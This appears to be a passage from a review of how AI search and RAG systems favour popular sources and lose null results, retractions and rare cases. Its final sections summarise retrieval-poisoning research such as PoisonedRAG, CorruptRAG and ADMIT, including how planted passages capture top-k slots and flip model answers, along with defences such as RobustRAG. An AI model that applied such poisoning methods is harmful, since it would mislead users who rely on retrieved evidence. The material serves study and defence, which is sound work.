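Free access complicates any audit based on citation counts alone. Researchers are probably more likely to cite a paper they can read for free, and a model's developers are more likely to have its text. Between 77% and 92% of the confirmed references in Naser's audit were open access, compared with 50% to 55% of the literature generally. Some of the apparent preference for popular papers may therefore be due to their availability. The list of Spanish plume articles is public, so researchers could add citation counts to it and test this for that subject.

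### Brands and news outlets

Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, audited shopping advice from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar. They asked 80 questions in Italian (for example, which motorbike insurance to choose) about insurance, travel, sport, and fashion and beauty. They asked each question repeatedly, with and without web search, and with and without a description of the buyer. The 19,200 answers mentioned 1,176 brands often enough to analyse. They measured each brand's popularity by how often people in Italy search for it on Google.

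With web search on, brands in the most popular fifth got 1.4 to 2.8 times as many mentions and citations as the average brand. The absolute differences are small because the answers cover so many brands. A brand with ten times as many Google searches as another appeared in 0.87 more answers per hundred without web search and 0.89 more with it.

Searching the web did not reduce the bias. One reason may be that the model's memory affects the search. GPT-5.5 writes its first query before it receives any results, and in travel, that query already contained 45% of the mentioned brands from the most popular fifth, compared with 7% of those from the least popular fifth. In insurance, the figures were only 8% and 1%. Web pages about shopping may also favour popular brands about as much as the models do. Monaco and colleagues can't rule this out because they had no ordinary search engine as a baseline.

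The audit probably understates how much obscure brands lose, because it included a brand only if at least one system mentioned it five times. However, fame alone may not explain the pattern. When Monaco and colleagues put different names on the same product page, a real brand ranked above an invented one, but a better-known real brand did no better than a lesser-known one.

Describing the buyer's circumstances and attitude to price in the prompt somewhat weakened the link between popularity and mentions. A tenfold rise in popularity came with 0.80 to 0.89 extra mentions per hundred answers, depending on the description, compared with 0.98 without one. The drop was statistically significant for two of the three descriptions.

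Audits of news and general web sources also find concentration, according to a summary in *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026). Yang (2025) analysed more than 366,000 citations from OpenAI, Perplexity and Google systems. The providers chose different sources but showed similar patterns of concentration. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 real queries to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and found that a core of websites recurred, while a long tail of others rarely appeared. For political news, Monaco and colleagues point to Dai and colleagues (2025), whose study of model citations suggests that an outlet's name can matter more than what it published.

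Ordinary search engines also concentrate attention, so it is more useful to ask whether AI search does so to a greater degree. Monaco and colleagues cite a comparison by Kirsten and colleagues (2026) in which generative engines drew on a wider range of sources than traditional web search. Grossman and colleagues (2026), also summarised in *From Prompt to Recommendation*, found little overlap between the sources of Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini, so a website that one system ignores may appear in another. This helps the website more than it helps a user who reads a single answer, because each answer can draw on a narrow range of sources even when thousands of answers together draw on a wide one.

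### Popular, or just better?

If an assistant recommends a paper with 1,000 citations over one with 20, it may have relied on the first paper's fame, or it may have picked the better paper, whose quality also explains its citations. Experiments can separate these explanations by swapping the labels on the same text. An audit instead needs a baseline that accounts for quality, and the available ones don't.

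A field's median citation count is a poor baseline because it includes thousands of papers that nobody would recommend in answer to the question. Human reference lists are a better one, but *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) found that researchers systematically cite works that aren't on their topic, such as foundational papers and the software they used. A system that replaces these works with more relevant papers will look less accurate when scored against human lists. Human authors also have their own reasons for citing famous work, so a system could match their lists perfectly and be just as biased.

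Some evidence suggests that citation counts add little once a paper is on the right subject. *Local Citation Recommendation Without Graph Signals* (2026) ranked passages with Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B and then mixed in each source paper's citation count. This generally made the ranking worse at recovering the papers that review articles cited. Among papers with similar content, review authors apparently did not much favour the more cited ones. This counts against adding a citation score to the ranking, as OpenScholar does, although agreement with review authors is only one measure of a good ranking.

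Auditors see only a system's final output, so they can't tell whether the search, the cut-off or the generator excluded a paper. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026), whose author runs a company that sells AI-visibility software, makes this point about differences between search engines. Asta displays some of its steps but is still hard to follow. For half of the questions, its report cited more papers than its search had marked as relevant.

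*When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) tested how models choose citations when they don't have to search for papers. Each model received 30 papers, without citation counts, and could cite at most ten. Every model concentrated its citations on some papers far more than chance would predict, and kept leaving others out, even after about 13 opportunities to cite them. Domain experts who worked from the same lists showed no comparable effect.

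Neither access nor a visible citation count can explain that result. But the comparison with experts is less clear-cut than it looks. If different experts completed different prompts, their varied tastes would have spread the citations more widely than a single model would, even if each expert was just as selective as the model. This difference would still matter in practice, because many researchers now consult the same few models.

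### Narrower answers and changed minds

For an echo chamber to form, narrow answers must also change what people believe or write.

The evidence is mixed on whether AI answers cite a narrower range of sources. Models concentrate their citations when they choose from a fixed list or from memory, but AI search engines differ a lot from one another and may draw on more websites than ordinary search. Models can also play down disagreement when they describe the sources they cite. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) compared scientists' citation sentences with sentences that models wrote for the same places in the text, and found that the models were less critical. A failed replication matters to later readers mainly because people cite it against the original finding. If a model cites both papers without mentioning that they disagree, readers may not learn that the original finding is disputed, even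 though the replication is in the reference list.

However, the best evidence on what people do next is that Bing users moved towards papers with fewer citations, relative to Google users, after Microsoft added Bing Chat, which used GPT-4, in February 2023. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, analysed 246 million views and downloads of papers on arXiv, a preprint server, and compared the papers that people reached through each search engine before and after that date. Relative to Google users, Bing users also opened books 26.3% more often, and the median age of the papers they read fell by 0.18 years.

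The same shift appeared in researchers' papers. After an author's abstracts first showed signs of AI-written text, the works they cited were on average 0.379 years newer and had a 2.34% lower citation impact, compared with a control group. These papers enter the collections that later systems search, unlike the articles in Druck and Smith's simulations.

These effects are small, and newer papers have had less time to collect citations, so some of the drop may only reflect a preference for recent work. The Bing figures also include people who ignored the chat feature, and the data predate deep-research tools. Kusumegi and colleagues do not claim to have shown cause and effect. Still, if AI search were pushing scientists strongly towards the best-known papers, these data should show some sign of it.

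The finding doesn't contradict Algaba and colleagues, who measured what GPT-4o suggests from memory. People with a search engine can ignore a model's suggestions or ask it about something obscure.

Knowing which sources a system reads and cites also doesn't show whether users believe its answers. Li and Aral (2025), cited in *Scoring With the Engine*, found that citations can raise users' trust in an answer even when the citations are wrong. A one-sided answer with links may therefore persuade people more than the same answer without them, although people can trust an answer without changing their opinion. A direct test would measure people's views on a disputed question before and after they used AI search, compare the changes with those in a group using ordinary search, and preferably check again some weeks later.

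### Flooding the web

The best-known attempt to plant material in chatbots' sources is the Pravda network, a group of websites run from Moscow that republishes pro-Kremlin claims. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* reports that it had 150 domains and about 3.6 million articles. Its output has since grown, with PulseZ reporting that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, counted up to 23,000 articles a day in one month of May, compared with about 6,000 a day in 2024.

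In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, tested ten chatbots on false claims spread by the Pravda network. AIN's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini and other chatbots spread Russian propaganda* (2025) lists the chatbots as ChatGPT-4o, You.com's Smart Assistant, Grok, Pi, Le Chat, Copilot, Meta AI, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity. They repeated the false claims in 33.5% of answers, identified them as disinformation in 48.2% and gave no clear verdict in 18.2%. Seven of the ten cited Pravda articles directly, according to Nukta.

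*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) found much less disinformation. Working from Manchester and Bern, the researchers gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked narratives. Only 5% of the responses repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation websites. A University of Technology Sydney account of the dispute (UTS, 2025) quotes these figures. Its writer also tested ChatGPT and Copilot with two of the false claims NewsGuard had used, and both chatbots rejected the claims and linked to fact-checkers.

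The two results conflict less than they appear to. NewsGuard deliberately chose claims that the network was known to push, so its 33.5% failure rate reflects unfavourable conditions, and the ordinary user's risk is presumably far lower. It also tested six more chatbots than Alyukov and colleagues did. Their audit used just 13 prompts, so a different selection could easily change the lower figure, and they describe the audit as preliminary.

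Neither figure directly measures the network's influence. A chatbot may repeat a claim it found elsewhere, since such stories often pass through many fringe outlets. It may also cite a Pravda article while debunking it, as some did in NewsGuard's test. To measure the effect of the flooding, auditors would need to know what the chatbots would have answered without it.

Alyukov and colleagues attribute most of the references they found to data voids, which are subjects with few reliable sources. Planted articles can more easily crowd out genuine ones on these subjects. Suppose a network plants 20 articles on a subject that only three genuine articles cover. A random draw of five articles has a 46% chance of containing only planted ones. If 300 genuine articles cover the subject, a draw of five has only a 28% chance of including any of the 20 planted ones.

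Data voids and deliberate flooding are therefore compatible explanations. Flooding works best where there is a void, and a network that publishes on everything will fill some voids whether or not it aims for them. Lawfare describes false stories reaching chatbots this way after saturating outlets that few reliable sources contradicted. The practical disagreement is about the remedy. Alyukov and colleagues would put more effort into reliable coverage of neglected subjects, which would also help against errors nobody planted.

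Minority evidence is often found in data voids, topics on which few documents exist. A modest number of planted articles could overwhelm the doctor's 20 documents on liver damage, but distorting the answer to a question about a famous drug with thousands of papers would take far more.

Where material is posted may matter more than how much is posted. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), researchers published matching material on five pairs of platforms and watched ten AI search services for signs of it. In each pair, the services already cited one platform often and the other rarely or never. The post on the often-cited platform produced the first visible signal in all five pairs. The best of the other platforms needed 20 posts before anything appeared, and 40 posts on a self-hosted WordPress site produced no citation within a week.

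Five pairs are too few to measure reliably how much the choice of platform matters compared with the number of posts, and a week may be too short a test for a new website. But if the pattern holds, millions of articles on obscure domains could have less effect than a few posts on a platform that AI search services already cite. A patient group that publishes its reports of side effects on its own website would face the same barrier.

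## Evidence from science and medicine: null results, retractions and rare cases

The results of many medical trials are not public, unlike patient reports on an obscure website. According to *Balancing the Positives and Negatives* (2026), researchers publish only 53% of completed trials, and trials with statistically positive results are 2.69 times more likely to be published.

Suppose researchers complete 100 trials, half with positive results and half with null results (no statistically significant effect). At those rates, journals would publish about 39 of the positive trials and 14 of the null ones. Even a perfect retriever would return nearly three positive trials for every null one, and no reranker could recover the 36 null trials missing from the collection.

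Many null results are informative. For about 70% of the non-significant results from trials in leading journals, the data were more than ten times as likely if the treatment had no effect as if it worked.

Public registries list some trials that have no published results. *Intranasal administration of stem cells and their derivatives* (2026), a systematic review, found that 63% of the studies it identified had a registry entry but no published results. One was a placebo-controlled trial in 18 people with a severe lung condition, which had no reported results two years after it ended. Some of the others may be unfinished, so the 63% isn't a measure of how many failed trials went unpublished. A RAG system that indexed the registry could show a doctor that a trial existed, but not what it found.

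### The null result gap

In *Dead Science Walking*, Kargi Chauhan proposes a measure of how far a literature overstates its successes. The null result gap is the share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successful, minus the share that hold up:

$$\Delta=\Pr[C(h)=1\mid h\in L]-\Pr[h\in T\mid h\in L]$$

L is the published literature, C(h) = 1 means the literature presents hypothesis h as successful, and T is the set of hypotheses that are true or replicate. For psychology, Chauhan calculates a gap of 0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56. The 0.36 comes from a 2015 project that repeated 100 psychology studies and replicated about 36% of them. Chauhan assumes the 0.92 and gives no source for it. Chauhan also gives gaps of 0.60 for drug discovery and 0.35 for cancer biology, and describes all three as order-of-magnitude estimates.

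A failed replication doesn't prove a hypothesis false, because the second study may have been too small or have differed in some important way. The psychology gap could therefore be too large even if the 0.92 figure is right.

Despite its name, the gap doesn't measure how many null results are missing. If researchers tested 100 hypotheses, 50 of them true, and published only the 50 successes, every published hypothesis would look successful and hold up. The gap would be zero, although all 50 null results were missing.

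The same subtraction could show how much retrieval adds to the gap. Suppose 92% of the hypotheses in a literature looked successful and 97% of those in the documents a system retrieved did, while the same share held up in both sets. Retrieval would then have added five percentage points.

### The amplification index

Chauhan argues that an automated research system widens the gap at three stages, when it retrieves papers, writes from them and evaluates the result. Each stage has a multiplier:

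$$A_\Delta=\alpha_1\alpha_2\alpha_3=1.4\times1.3\times1.2\approx2.18$$

Chauhan acknowledges that these multipliers are assumed, not measured in any system. The evidence behind them is also indirect. The retrieval multiplier of 1.4 rests partly on a finding that researchers published strong results 40 percentage points more often than null ones. That is publication bias, which already contributes to the null result gap, so the index may count it twice.

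Chauhan points out that lower multipliers (1.2, 1.15 and 1.1) still give an amplification of 1.52. But the definition requires every multiplier to be at least 1, so the formula cannot show a reduction in bias, even at a stage that corrects it, such as a reranker that favours replications.

The paper then uses the same symbol for a second quantity, the gap multiplied by the index (0.56 × 2.18, or about 1.22). A difference between two shares can't exceed 1, so 1.22 can't be a larger gap. Chauhan says it isn't a probability and describes it as a sign of saturation, but it has no clear unit. It is reasonable to argue that biases in the same direction can compound, but the index of 2.18 doesn't measure by how much.

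### Ego depletion

Ego depletion is the idea that self-control draws on a limited resource, so people who have just exerted self-control do worse on the next task that requires it. Many experiments seemed to support the idea, and review articles treated it as established. In 2016, a large preregistered replication across many laboratories found little support for the effect.

Chauhan imagines someone asking an AI research system in 2026 for ways to improve self-control. If the system retrieves only the earlier papers, it can propose an intervention that depends on ego depletion and cite only real studies. A check for fabricated references would find no problem, and an automated reviewer may reward the proposal for its novelty and citations.

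The top-k cut-off makes this plausible, because the replication is a single document even if many laboratories took part. With 95 supporting papers and five critical ones, a random draw of five would miss all the critical papers 77% of the time.

However, Chauhan did not run the query on any system, so the case shows how the error could happen but not how often it does. Ego depletion is also probably one of the easier cases, because the failed replication is well known. Other papers discuss it, and a current model has probably learned about it in training. When a replication of an obscure finding fails, there may be only one paper to retrieve.

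### Why a search might miss a null result

People often phrase a search as a hypothesis, such as "Does this supplement improve memory?" Chauhan argues that abstracts supporting the hypothesis tend to resemble the query more than null reports do, since null reports may describe methods or failed effects in different language. Authors are also less likely to mention negative findings than positive ones in titles, abstracts and keywords. If a trial measured five outcomes but its abstract mentions only the one that improved, a search over abstracts can't find the other four.

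This argument doesn't apply to every null report. An abstract stating that the supplement did not improve memory shares nearly all its words with the query, so it could score as highly as a positive one. The disadvantage should be greatest when the authors used different terms from the query or left the null result out of the abstract.

No published study appears to have directly tested whether RAG tools retrieve null results less often than positive ones. *Coverage Under Contradiction* (2026) offers a related benchmark, which tests whether retrieval still finds evidence that conflicts with what language models learned in training.

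### Comparison with systematic reviews

A systematic review aims to find every eligible study, which means screening many irrelevant ones. In one review of breast reconstruction, researchers screened 6,308 records to find 41 eligible publications. People increasingly use RAG systems for literature reviews, but a system that passes five or 20 documents to a language model is designed for a different task.

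Lau and Golder (2025), in *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, gave the questions from four published reviews to Elicit Pro, a research assistant that they describe as running on GPT-3. Elicit selected the 500 papers it ranked as most relevant from the Semantic Scholar database, then screened them against the reviews' criteria. Lau and Golder recorded where it lost each publication:

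| Review | Publications in the review | Kept by Elicit | Found but screened out | Indexed but not found | Not indexed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms of vaping | 56 | 14 | 11 | 26 | 5 |
| Physical activity | 50 | 12 | 11 | 22 | 5 |
| Fertility treatment | 48 | 32 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| Breast reconstruction | 41 | 12 | 8 | 21 | 0 |
| Total | 195 | 70 | 34 | 76 | 15 |

Of the 125 lost publications, 76 were in the database but ranked outside the top 500, so a better ranking could have recovered them. Only 15 were not in the database. The screening step removed the other 34, including one that met every criterion but scored 4.8 when the cut-off required more than 4.8. For these reviews, retrieval and screening lost far more publications than gaps in the database did. But the table covers only publications the reviewers had found, so it can't include trials whose results nobody published.

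Elicit kept only a quarter of the publications on the harms of vaping, the topic closest to the doctor's question about liver damage. But it also found 11 eligible publications that the original searches for the four reviews had missed. Systematic reviewers can't be sure they have found everything either, and *A practical guide to evaluating sensitivity of literature search strings* (Lagisz, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that reviewers rarely check how much their searches miss.

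Other tests also found large losses. In *Evaluation of AI Tools Versus the PRISMA Method for Literature Search* (2025), Elicit found 26 of the 106 studies in four glaucoma reviews. *AutoSynthesis* (2026) reports that its meta-analysis agent recovered five of the seven studies in one published analysis. The agent's search missed one of the remaining two, and it couldn't obtain the full text of the other.

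Newer general-purpose chatbots vary widely in how many relevant studies they find. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, asked three chatbots with web search to find primary studies on questions from 20 reviews by Cochrane, an organisation known for rigorous systematic reviews. On average, a response from GPT-5.5 cited 63.1% of the studies in the matching review, compared with 37.0% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 17.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The chatbots found 42.8% of the studies when the user identified as a researcher and 36.1% when the user identified as a patient. The prompts didn't ask for every study, so some of the shortfall may be because the chatbots reasonably gave short lists.

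The chatbots favoured larger studies. Each doubling of a study's sample size raised its odds of being cited in at least one response by 50%, so a trial with 400 participants had about 3.4 times the odds of one with 50. This preference is often sensible because larger trials give more precise estimates, but a similar preference would make single-patient reports of rare side effects harder to find.

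The studies the chatbots found also had more citations per year (a median of 5.50, versus 2.33 for those they missed), but this difference was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for sample size, year and open access. That is some evidence against popularity bias, but the test was not very sensitive, because Liu and colleagues counted a study as found if it appeared in any of 36 responses. An obscure study cited once therefore counted the same as a famous one cited every time.

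They also did not separate positive from null results. Researchers could label the 442 studies in the test as positive or null and compare how often the chatbots cited each kind. This would measure the bias that retrieval adds, because expert reviewers were able to find every study on the list.

### Retracted papers without their retractions

When a journal retracts a paper, it publishes a single notice, but hundreds of other documents may cite the paper. A system can easily retrieve the paper or the documents that cite it without the notice, even if no attacker has planted anything.

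MIT Technology Review reported in September 2025 on a test using 21 retracted papers. Elicit cited five of them without mentioning the retraction, Perplexity 11, Ai2 ScholarQA 17 and Consensus 18. Consensus then added retraction data from several sources and cited only five in a repeat test.

Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, asked nine free tools for overviews of the topics of 15 retracted papers. Microsoft Copilot included the retracted paper without a warning in two cases, ChatGPT 4, ChatGPT 5 and Gemini 2.5 in three each, Claude 3.5, Perplexity, Consensus and ScienceOS in six each, and SciSpace in eight. These differences are too small to rank the tools reliably. A tool may also have omitted a paper for reasons unrelated to its retraction, so Copilot's low count doesn't show that it recognised the other 13 papers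 as retracted.

Generators often fail to recognise retracted papers from memory, which makes them a poor substitute for retraction data. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three models without web access the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted papers. GPT OSS 120B identified 18% as retracted, Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 70B 12%.

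One likely reason is that the training text often lacks the notices. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, estimates that peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers for training language models, contains about 12,200 retracted papers. For 79% of them, nothing in the collection mentions the retraction. These figures rely on an AI model's readings, and Gracia co-founded a company that develops the measurement tool.

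Gracia's experiment on corrections to EU law suggests that a label could help considerably. Five models had to choose whether an original passage or its corrected version applies. Without labels, they chose the corrected version 53% of the time. When each passage carried its date and a label identifying the correction, the four larger models (Mistral Small 3.2, Mistral Medium 3.5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 235B) chose correctly in 99% to 100% of cases, and Mistral 7B in 65%. The labels made the question easy, but a RAG system could add similar ones to retracted papers using data that the publishing database Crossref already provides.

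Labelling retracted papers is safer than removing them automatically, since not every retraction means that the findings are wrong. Of the retracted papers that Gracia matched to peS2o, 27% were retracted for errors or unreliable results, 11% for plagiarism and 10% for duplicate publication, according to their notices.

Null results have no equivalent label. Chauhan proposes machine-readable databases that record each null result's hypothesis, protocol, outcome and effect size. These could make available some evidence that no reranker can surface today.

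### Criticism that disappears in the writing

A model can also retrieve a critical paper and then understate its criticism. *Citing Less Critically* found that models were less critical than scientists when citing other work. In the study, six models chose citations and wrote replacement sentences for 1,746 papers on language processing. Another model then classified each sentence as supporting the cited work, contrasting with it or only mentioning it.

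Human authors wrote contrasting sentences 19% of the time, while the models did so between about 11% (Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 4 Maverick) and 17% (DeepSeek-V3.2) of the time. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-72B were in between. When the models replaced a contrasting human sentence, the new sentence was also contrasting in only 35% to 51% of cases and was supporting in 12.5% to 31%. Three human annotators saw the same shift in a small sample of GPT-5.1's sentences.

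Live web search did not increase GPT-5.1's share of contrasting sentences, which was 10.9% without it and 10.2% with it. In the same sample, a third of the human-written sentences were contrasting. This suggests that the problem lies partly in the generator, so better retrieval alone may not fix it.

The task may exaggerate the effect, though, because the models were given only the sentences on either side and some details about the paper, which often didn't show what the author disagreed with. Adding the full paragraph and the abstract made little difference, but those may not show the disagreement either. The "contrasting" label also covered rival methods that a paper improved on, which is much milder criticism than a failed replication.

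The models' choice of papers may matter more for minority evidence. Human authors tended to choose newer and less-cited work for contrasting citations than for supporting ones. The models' contrasting citations were 1.6 to 3.3 years older than the human ones. This preference for older work would leave out papers such as recent failed replications.

### Unusual patients

Medical RAG systems can also retrieve the records of similar patients, but an unusual patient may have few matches. *Stochastic Retrieval for Fairness–Accuracy Trade-offs in Clinical RAG* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2026) tested whether adding randomness to retrieval would make the retrieved patients more varied. The study used 4,485 discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records. For each patient, BM25 retrieved similar past cases. Llama 3.1 8B was then given the procedures those patients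 had undergone and asked to pick the current patient's main procedure from four options.

Accuracy was 0.80 without retrieval and 0.92 with the five highest-ranked cases, then fell to 0.90 with longer lists. Lunardi and colleagues also measured how far the mix of retrieved patients departed from the mix in the collection, with 0 as a perfect match. A setting called α controlled the randomness, with lower values giving more random choices. The results for gender with five cases were:

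| Retrieval | Accuracy | Departure from the collection's gender mix |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked cases | 0.92 | 0.324 |
| α = 8 | 0.87 for men, 0.89 for women | 0.287 |
| α = 4 | 0.87 for men, 0.89 for women | 0.199 |
| α = 2 | 0.78 for men, 0.80 for women | 0.176 |
| α = 1 | 0.78 for men, 0.80 for women | 0.175 |

At α = 4, accuracy fell by three to five points, but the set of patients was much more representative. Lowering α to 2 reduced accuracy by another nine points and improved the mix very little. A random draw of five patients from a collection that is 57% male would differ from the collection's gender mix by about 0.18 on average, so the lowest settings were close to choosing patients at random, which was no better than having no retrieval.

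The more representative sets did not noticeably help the under-represented groups. With ordinary ranking, accuracy for men and women already differed by only about 0.01, and accuracy fell for both groups as randomness increased.

The experiment measured demographic groups, so it is weak evidence about rare diagnoses. If three records in a collection of 4,485 described the same rare condition, a random draw of five would include at least one of them only 0.3% of the time. A search for the patient's symptoms would be much more likely to find one. The test's wrong options were procedures picked at random from a standard list, so they would seldom include a common procedure that most similar patients had undergone. The test could therefore rarely detect a model choosing that procedure for a patient who had needed something unusual.

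## Attack experiments with false documents, and the defences built against them

Retraction notices and null results go missing without anyone trying to hide them. An attacker who wanted to hide the three harm reports could add documents falsely claiming that large trials had ruled out liver damage. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) carried out what they describe as the first attack of this kind on RAG. According to them, a planted document has to rank in the top k for the targeted question and then make the generator give the attacker's answer.

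Attacks on Natural Questions worked best when the planted passages met both conditions, ranking high enough to be retrieved and leading the model to the attacker's answer. Copies of the question took all five places in the results, but the model gave the attacker's answer only 3% of the time. False passages with nothing added to help them rank took 48% of the places and succeeded 69% of the time. Passages designed to meet both conditions took 96% of the places and succeeded 97% of the time.

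The plain false passages did much better on HotpotQA, whose questions each require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. They took 99% of the places and succeeded every time, so a false passage on the right subject can sometimes rank highly without extra help.

### Five planted texts for five places

Zou and colleagues chose 100 factual questions from each of three datasets and a wrong answer to each. They planted five texts per question in collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. PaLM 2 then gave the chosen wrong answer to 97% of the questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS MARCO. Across all eight models tested (PaLM 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two sizes of LLaMA-2 and three of Vicuna), the attack's success rate ranged from 88% to 99%, even though the attacker could not inspect the retriever or the generator.

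The attacker planted only five texts among millions, but the generator read only the top five retrieved texts (k = 5), so about 96% of what it read on Natural Questions was planted. The experiment shows that an attacker can capture the top places for a known question. It is weak evidence of how a model handles conflicting texts, because the model had almost no genuine evidence to set against the false ones.

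Later experiments planted fewer texts. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes CorruptRAG, an attack that plants only one text per question and, according to the paper, still outperforms earlier attacks. PoisonedRAG is weaker when only one of its texts is present. *GRADA* (Zheng, Gema and colleagues, 2025) reports one-text success rates of 46.5% to 59% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 41% to 51% for Llama 3.1 8B. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports 24% to 48% for GPT-4o, but 70% to 81% for Llama 3.1 8B. The two papers' Llama figures differ by 24 to 30 points on the same attack and the same three question sets, so the details of the set-up evidently matter a lot.

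Even at the lower rates, one false text often prevailed over several genuine ones. This may be partly because many genuine texts don't answer the question. Zhou and colleagues cite an estimate that roughly 70% of retrieved documents don't directly contain the true answer.

### Fact-checking with genuine evidence present

In *ADMIT*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied the attack to fact-checking, where a system decides whether the retrieved passages support or refute a claim. From each of four datasets, they took 100 claims that the system had already judged supported or refuted using the unaltered collection. An attack succeeded only if it reversed that verdict, so a change to "not enough information" didn't count.

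In the harder version of the test, the system retrieved ten passages and the attacker planted at most five, which left at least half of the places to genuine passages. Wu and colleagues compared PoisonedRAG with their own attack, ADMIT, which revises a passage until it misleads a stand-in for the target system. The success rates against GPT-4o were:

| Claims | PoisonedRAG, one text | PoisonedRAG, five texts | ADMIT, one text | ADMIT, five texts |
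|---|---|---|---|---|
| General (FEVER) | 19% | 49% | 44% | 63% |
| Health (HealthVer) | 22% | 43% | 21% | 59% |
| Science (SciFact) | 28% | 75% | 48% | 82% |
| Climate (Climate-FEVER) | 37% | 62% | 40% | 67% |

PoisonedRAG's success rates are far below the 88% to 99% of the original experiments. The presence of genuine evidence probably explains most of the difference, though some may come from the change of task. Despite this evidence, ADMIT reversed most of GPT-4o's verdicts on all four datasets when five of the ten passages were planted.

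Wu and colleagues tested ADMIT on 11 models, including o1-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, and report an average success rate of 86%. That average seems to come from the easier version of the test, in which the system retrieves only five passages and the planted ones can again fill every place. With ten passages, the attack succeeded 65% of the time against commercial models, 67% against reasoning models and 80% against open models.

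Repeated searching didn't help either. The attack's success rate against search agents rose from 37–65% to 88–94% as more passages were planted. Wu and colleagues list as a limitation that the test covered only the text of passages, while real fact-checkers also look at who published something and when.

### False evidence on health questions

Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, skipped retrieval and put documents directly into the prompt. They used 22 questions on COVID-19 treatments and 27 on general health, such as whether zinc supplements improve pregnancy. Human assessors had already labelled web pages on each question as helpful or harmful. The researchers added six kinds of machine-written misinformation, of which the most effective was written from scratch to argue for the wrong answer.

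The table gives the share of correct answers to the general health questions, in neutral wording, when the model read a single document:

| Document in the prompt | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 81.6% | 70.4% |
| Helpful web page | 98.2% | 98.7% | 97.4% |
| Harmful web page | 37.7% | 43.4% | 36.0% |
| Misinformation written from scratch | 4.4% | 2.6% | 0.9% |

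DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, Phi-4 and Llama 3 8B followed the same pattern, answering 0.4% to 2.2% of the questions correctly in the last condition. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 could answer over 80% of the questions from memory, but a single false document overrode nearly all of that knowledge.

The models resisted the same kind of misinformation better on COVID-19 questions, where GPT-5 answered 31.1% correctly and GPT-4.1 answered 19.2%. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers trained the models harder against pandemic misinformation. If so, the models would be less able to resist misinformation about an obscure side effect.

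Adding one helpful document restored only part of the accuracy lost to misinformation. This test used only GPT-4.1, and the user's wording leaned towards the truth. On the general health questions, the model's accuracy was 1.7% with the misinformation alone and 39% to 45% with a helpful document added, depending slightly on the order of the documents. It did much better without retrieval, at 92.5%.

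GPT-4.1 was also given sets of ten passages that strongly favoured one side. With eight helpful passages and two false ones, it usually answered every question correctly. With eight passages of the strongest misinformation and two helpful ones, it was right about 4% of the time. The larger group came first in the prompt, so order may have contributed. Still, the two helpful passages were correct minority evidence that had reached the model, and they made almost no difference to the answer.

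### Getting past the search

These results assume that planted text reaches the generator, which often doesn't happen. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues tested 11 standard collections and found that ordinary queries never retrieved planted text unless it had been optimised for retrieval. Simple tricks to raise its rank helped only a little.

Chang and colleagues' finding seems to contradict that of Zou and colleagues, whose plain false passages took between 36% and 99% of the top places. The results probably differ because Chang and colleagues studied hidden instructions to the model, which need not relate to the user's question, whereas a false report about a drug's safety already resembles a question about that drug. Their finding is therefore a strong objection to experiments that plant unrelated text, but a weaker one to experiments that plant false evidence.

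Zou and colleagues also gave the attacker a considerable advantage by targeting the planted texts at the exact questions in the test. A real attacker would have to guess how the doctor will phrase her question. The system also ranked documents only by their similarity to the question, whereas a web search engine uses many other signals. RobustRAG, one of the defences, therefore concentrates on the case where an attacker gets one passage into the top ten.

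Amirshahi and colleagues included one test with a reranker, in which machine-written misinformation filled more than nine of the top ten places on average. But the pool contained six such documents for every helpful one. Misinformation made up about 77% of the general health documents before any ranking, so a random draw would also have filled most of the places with it.

### RobustRAG

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) proposed the first of three defences, RobustRAG, in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. It works on the generator's side by having the model answer the question from each passage separately and then combining the answers. A planted passage can spoil the answer drawn from it, but it can't influence how the model reads the others.

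For multiple-choice questions, the system takes a majority vote. If the winning answer leads the runner-up by more votes than the attacker has passages, nothing the attacker writes can change the result. Xiang and colleagues can therefore certify some answers, that is, prove that they will stay correct whatever the planted text contains.

Free-text answers are harder to count, because "Everest" and "Mount Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each separate answer and keeps those that appear often enough. It then asks the model the question again with only the surviving keywords. A keyword survives if it appears in at least μ answers, where n is the number of passages that yielded an answer:

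$$\mu=\min(0.2\,n,\;3)$$

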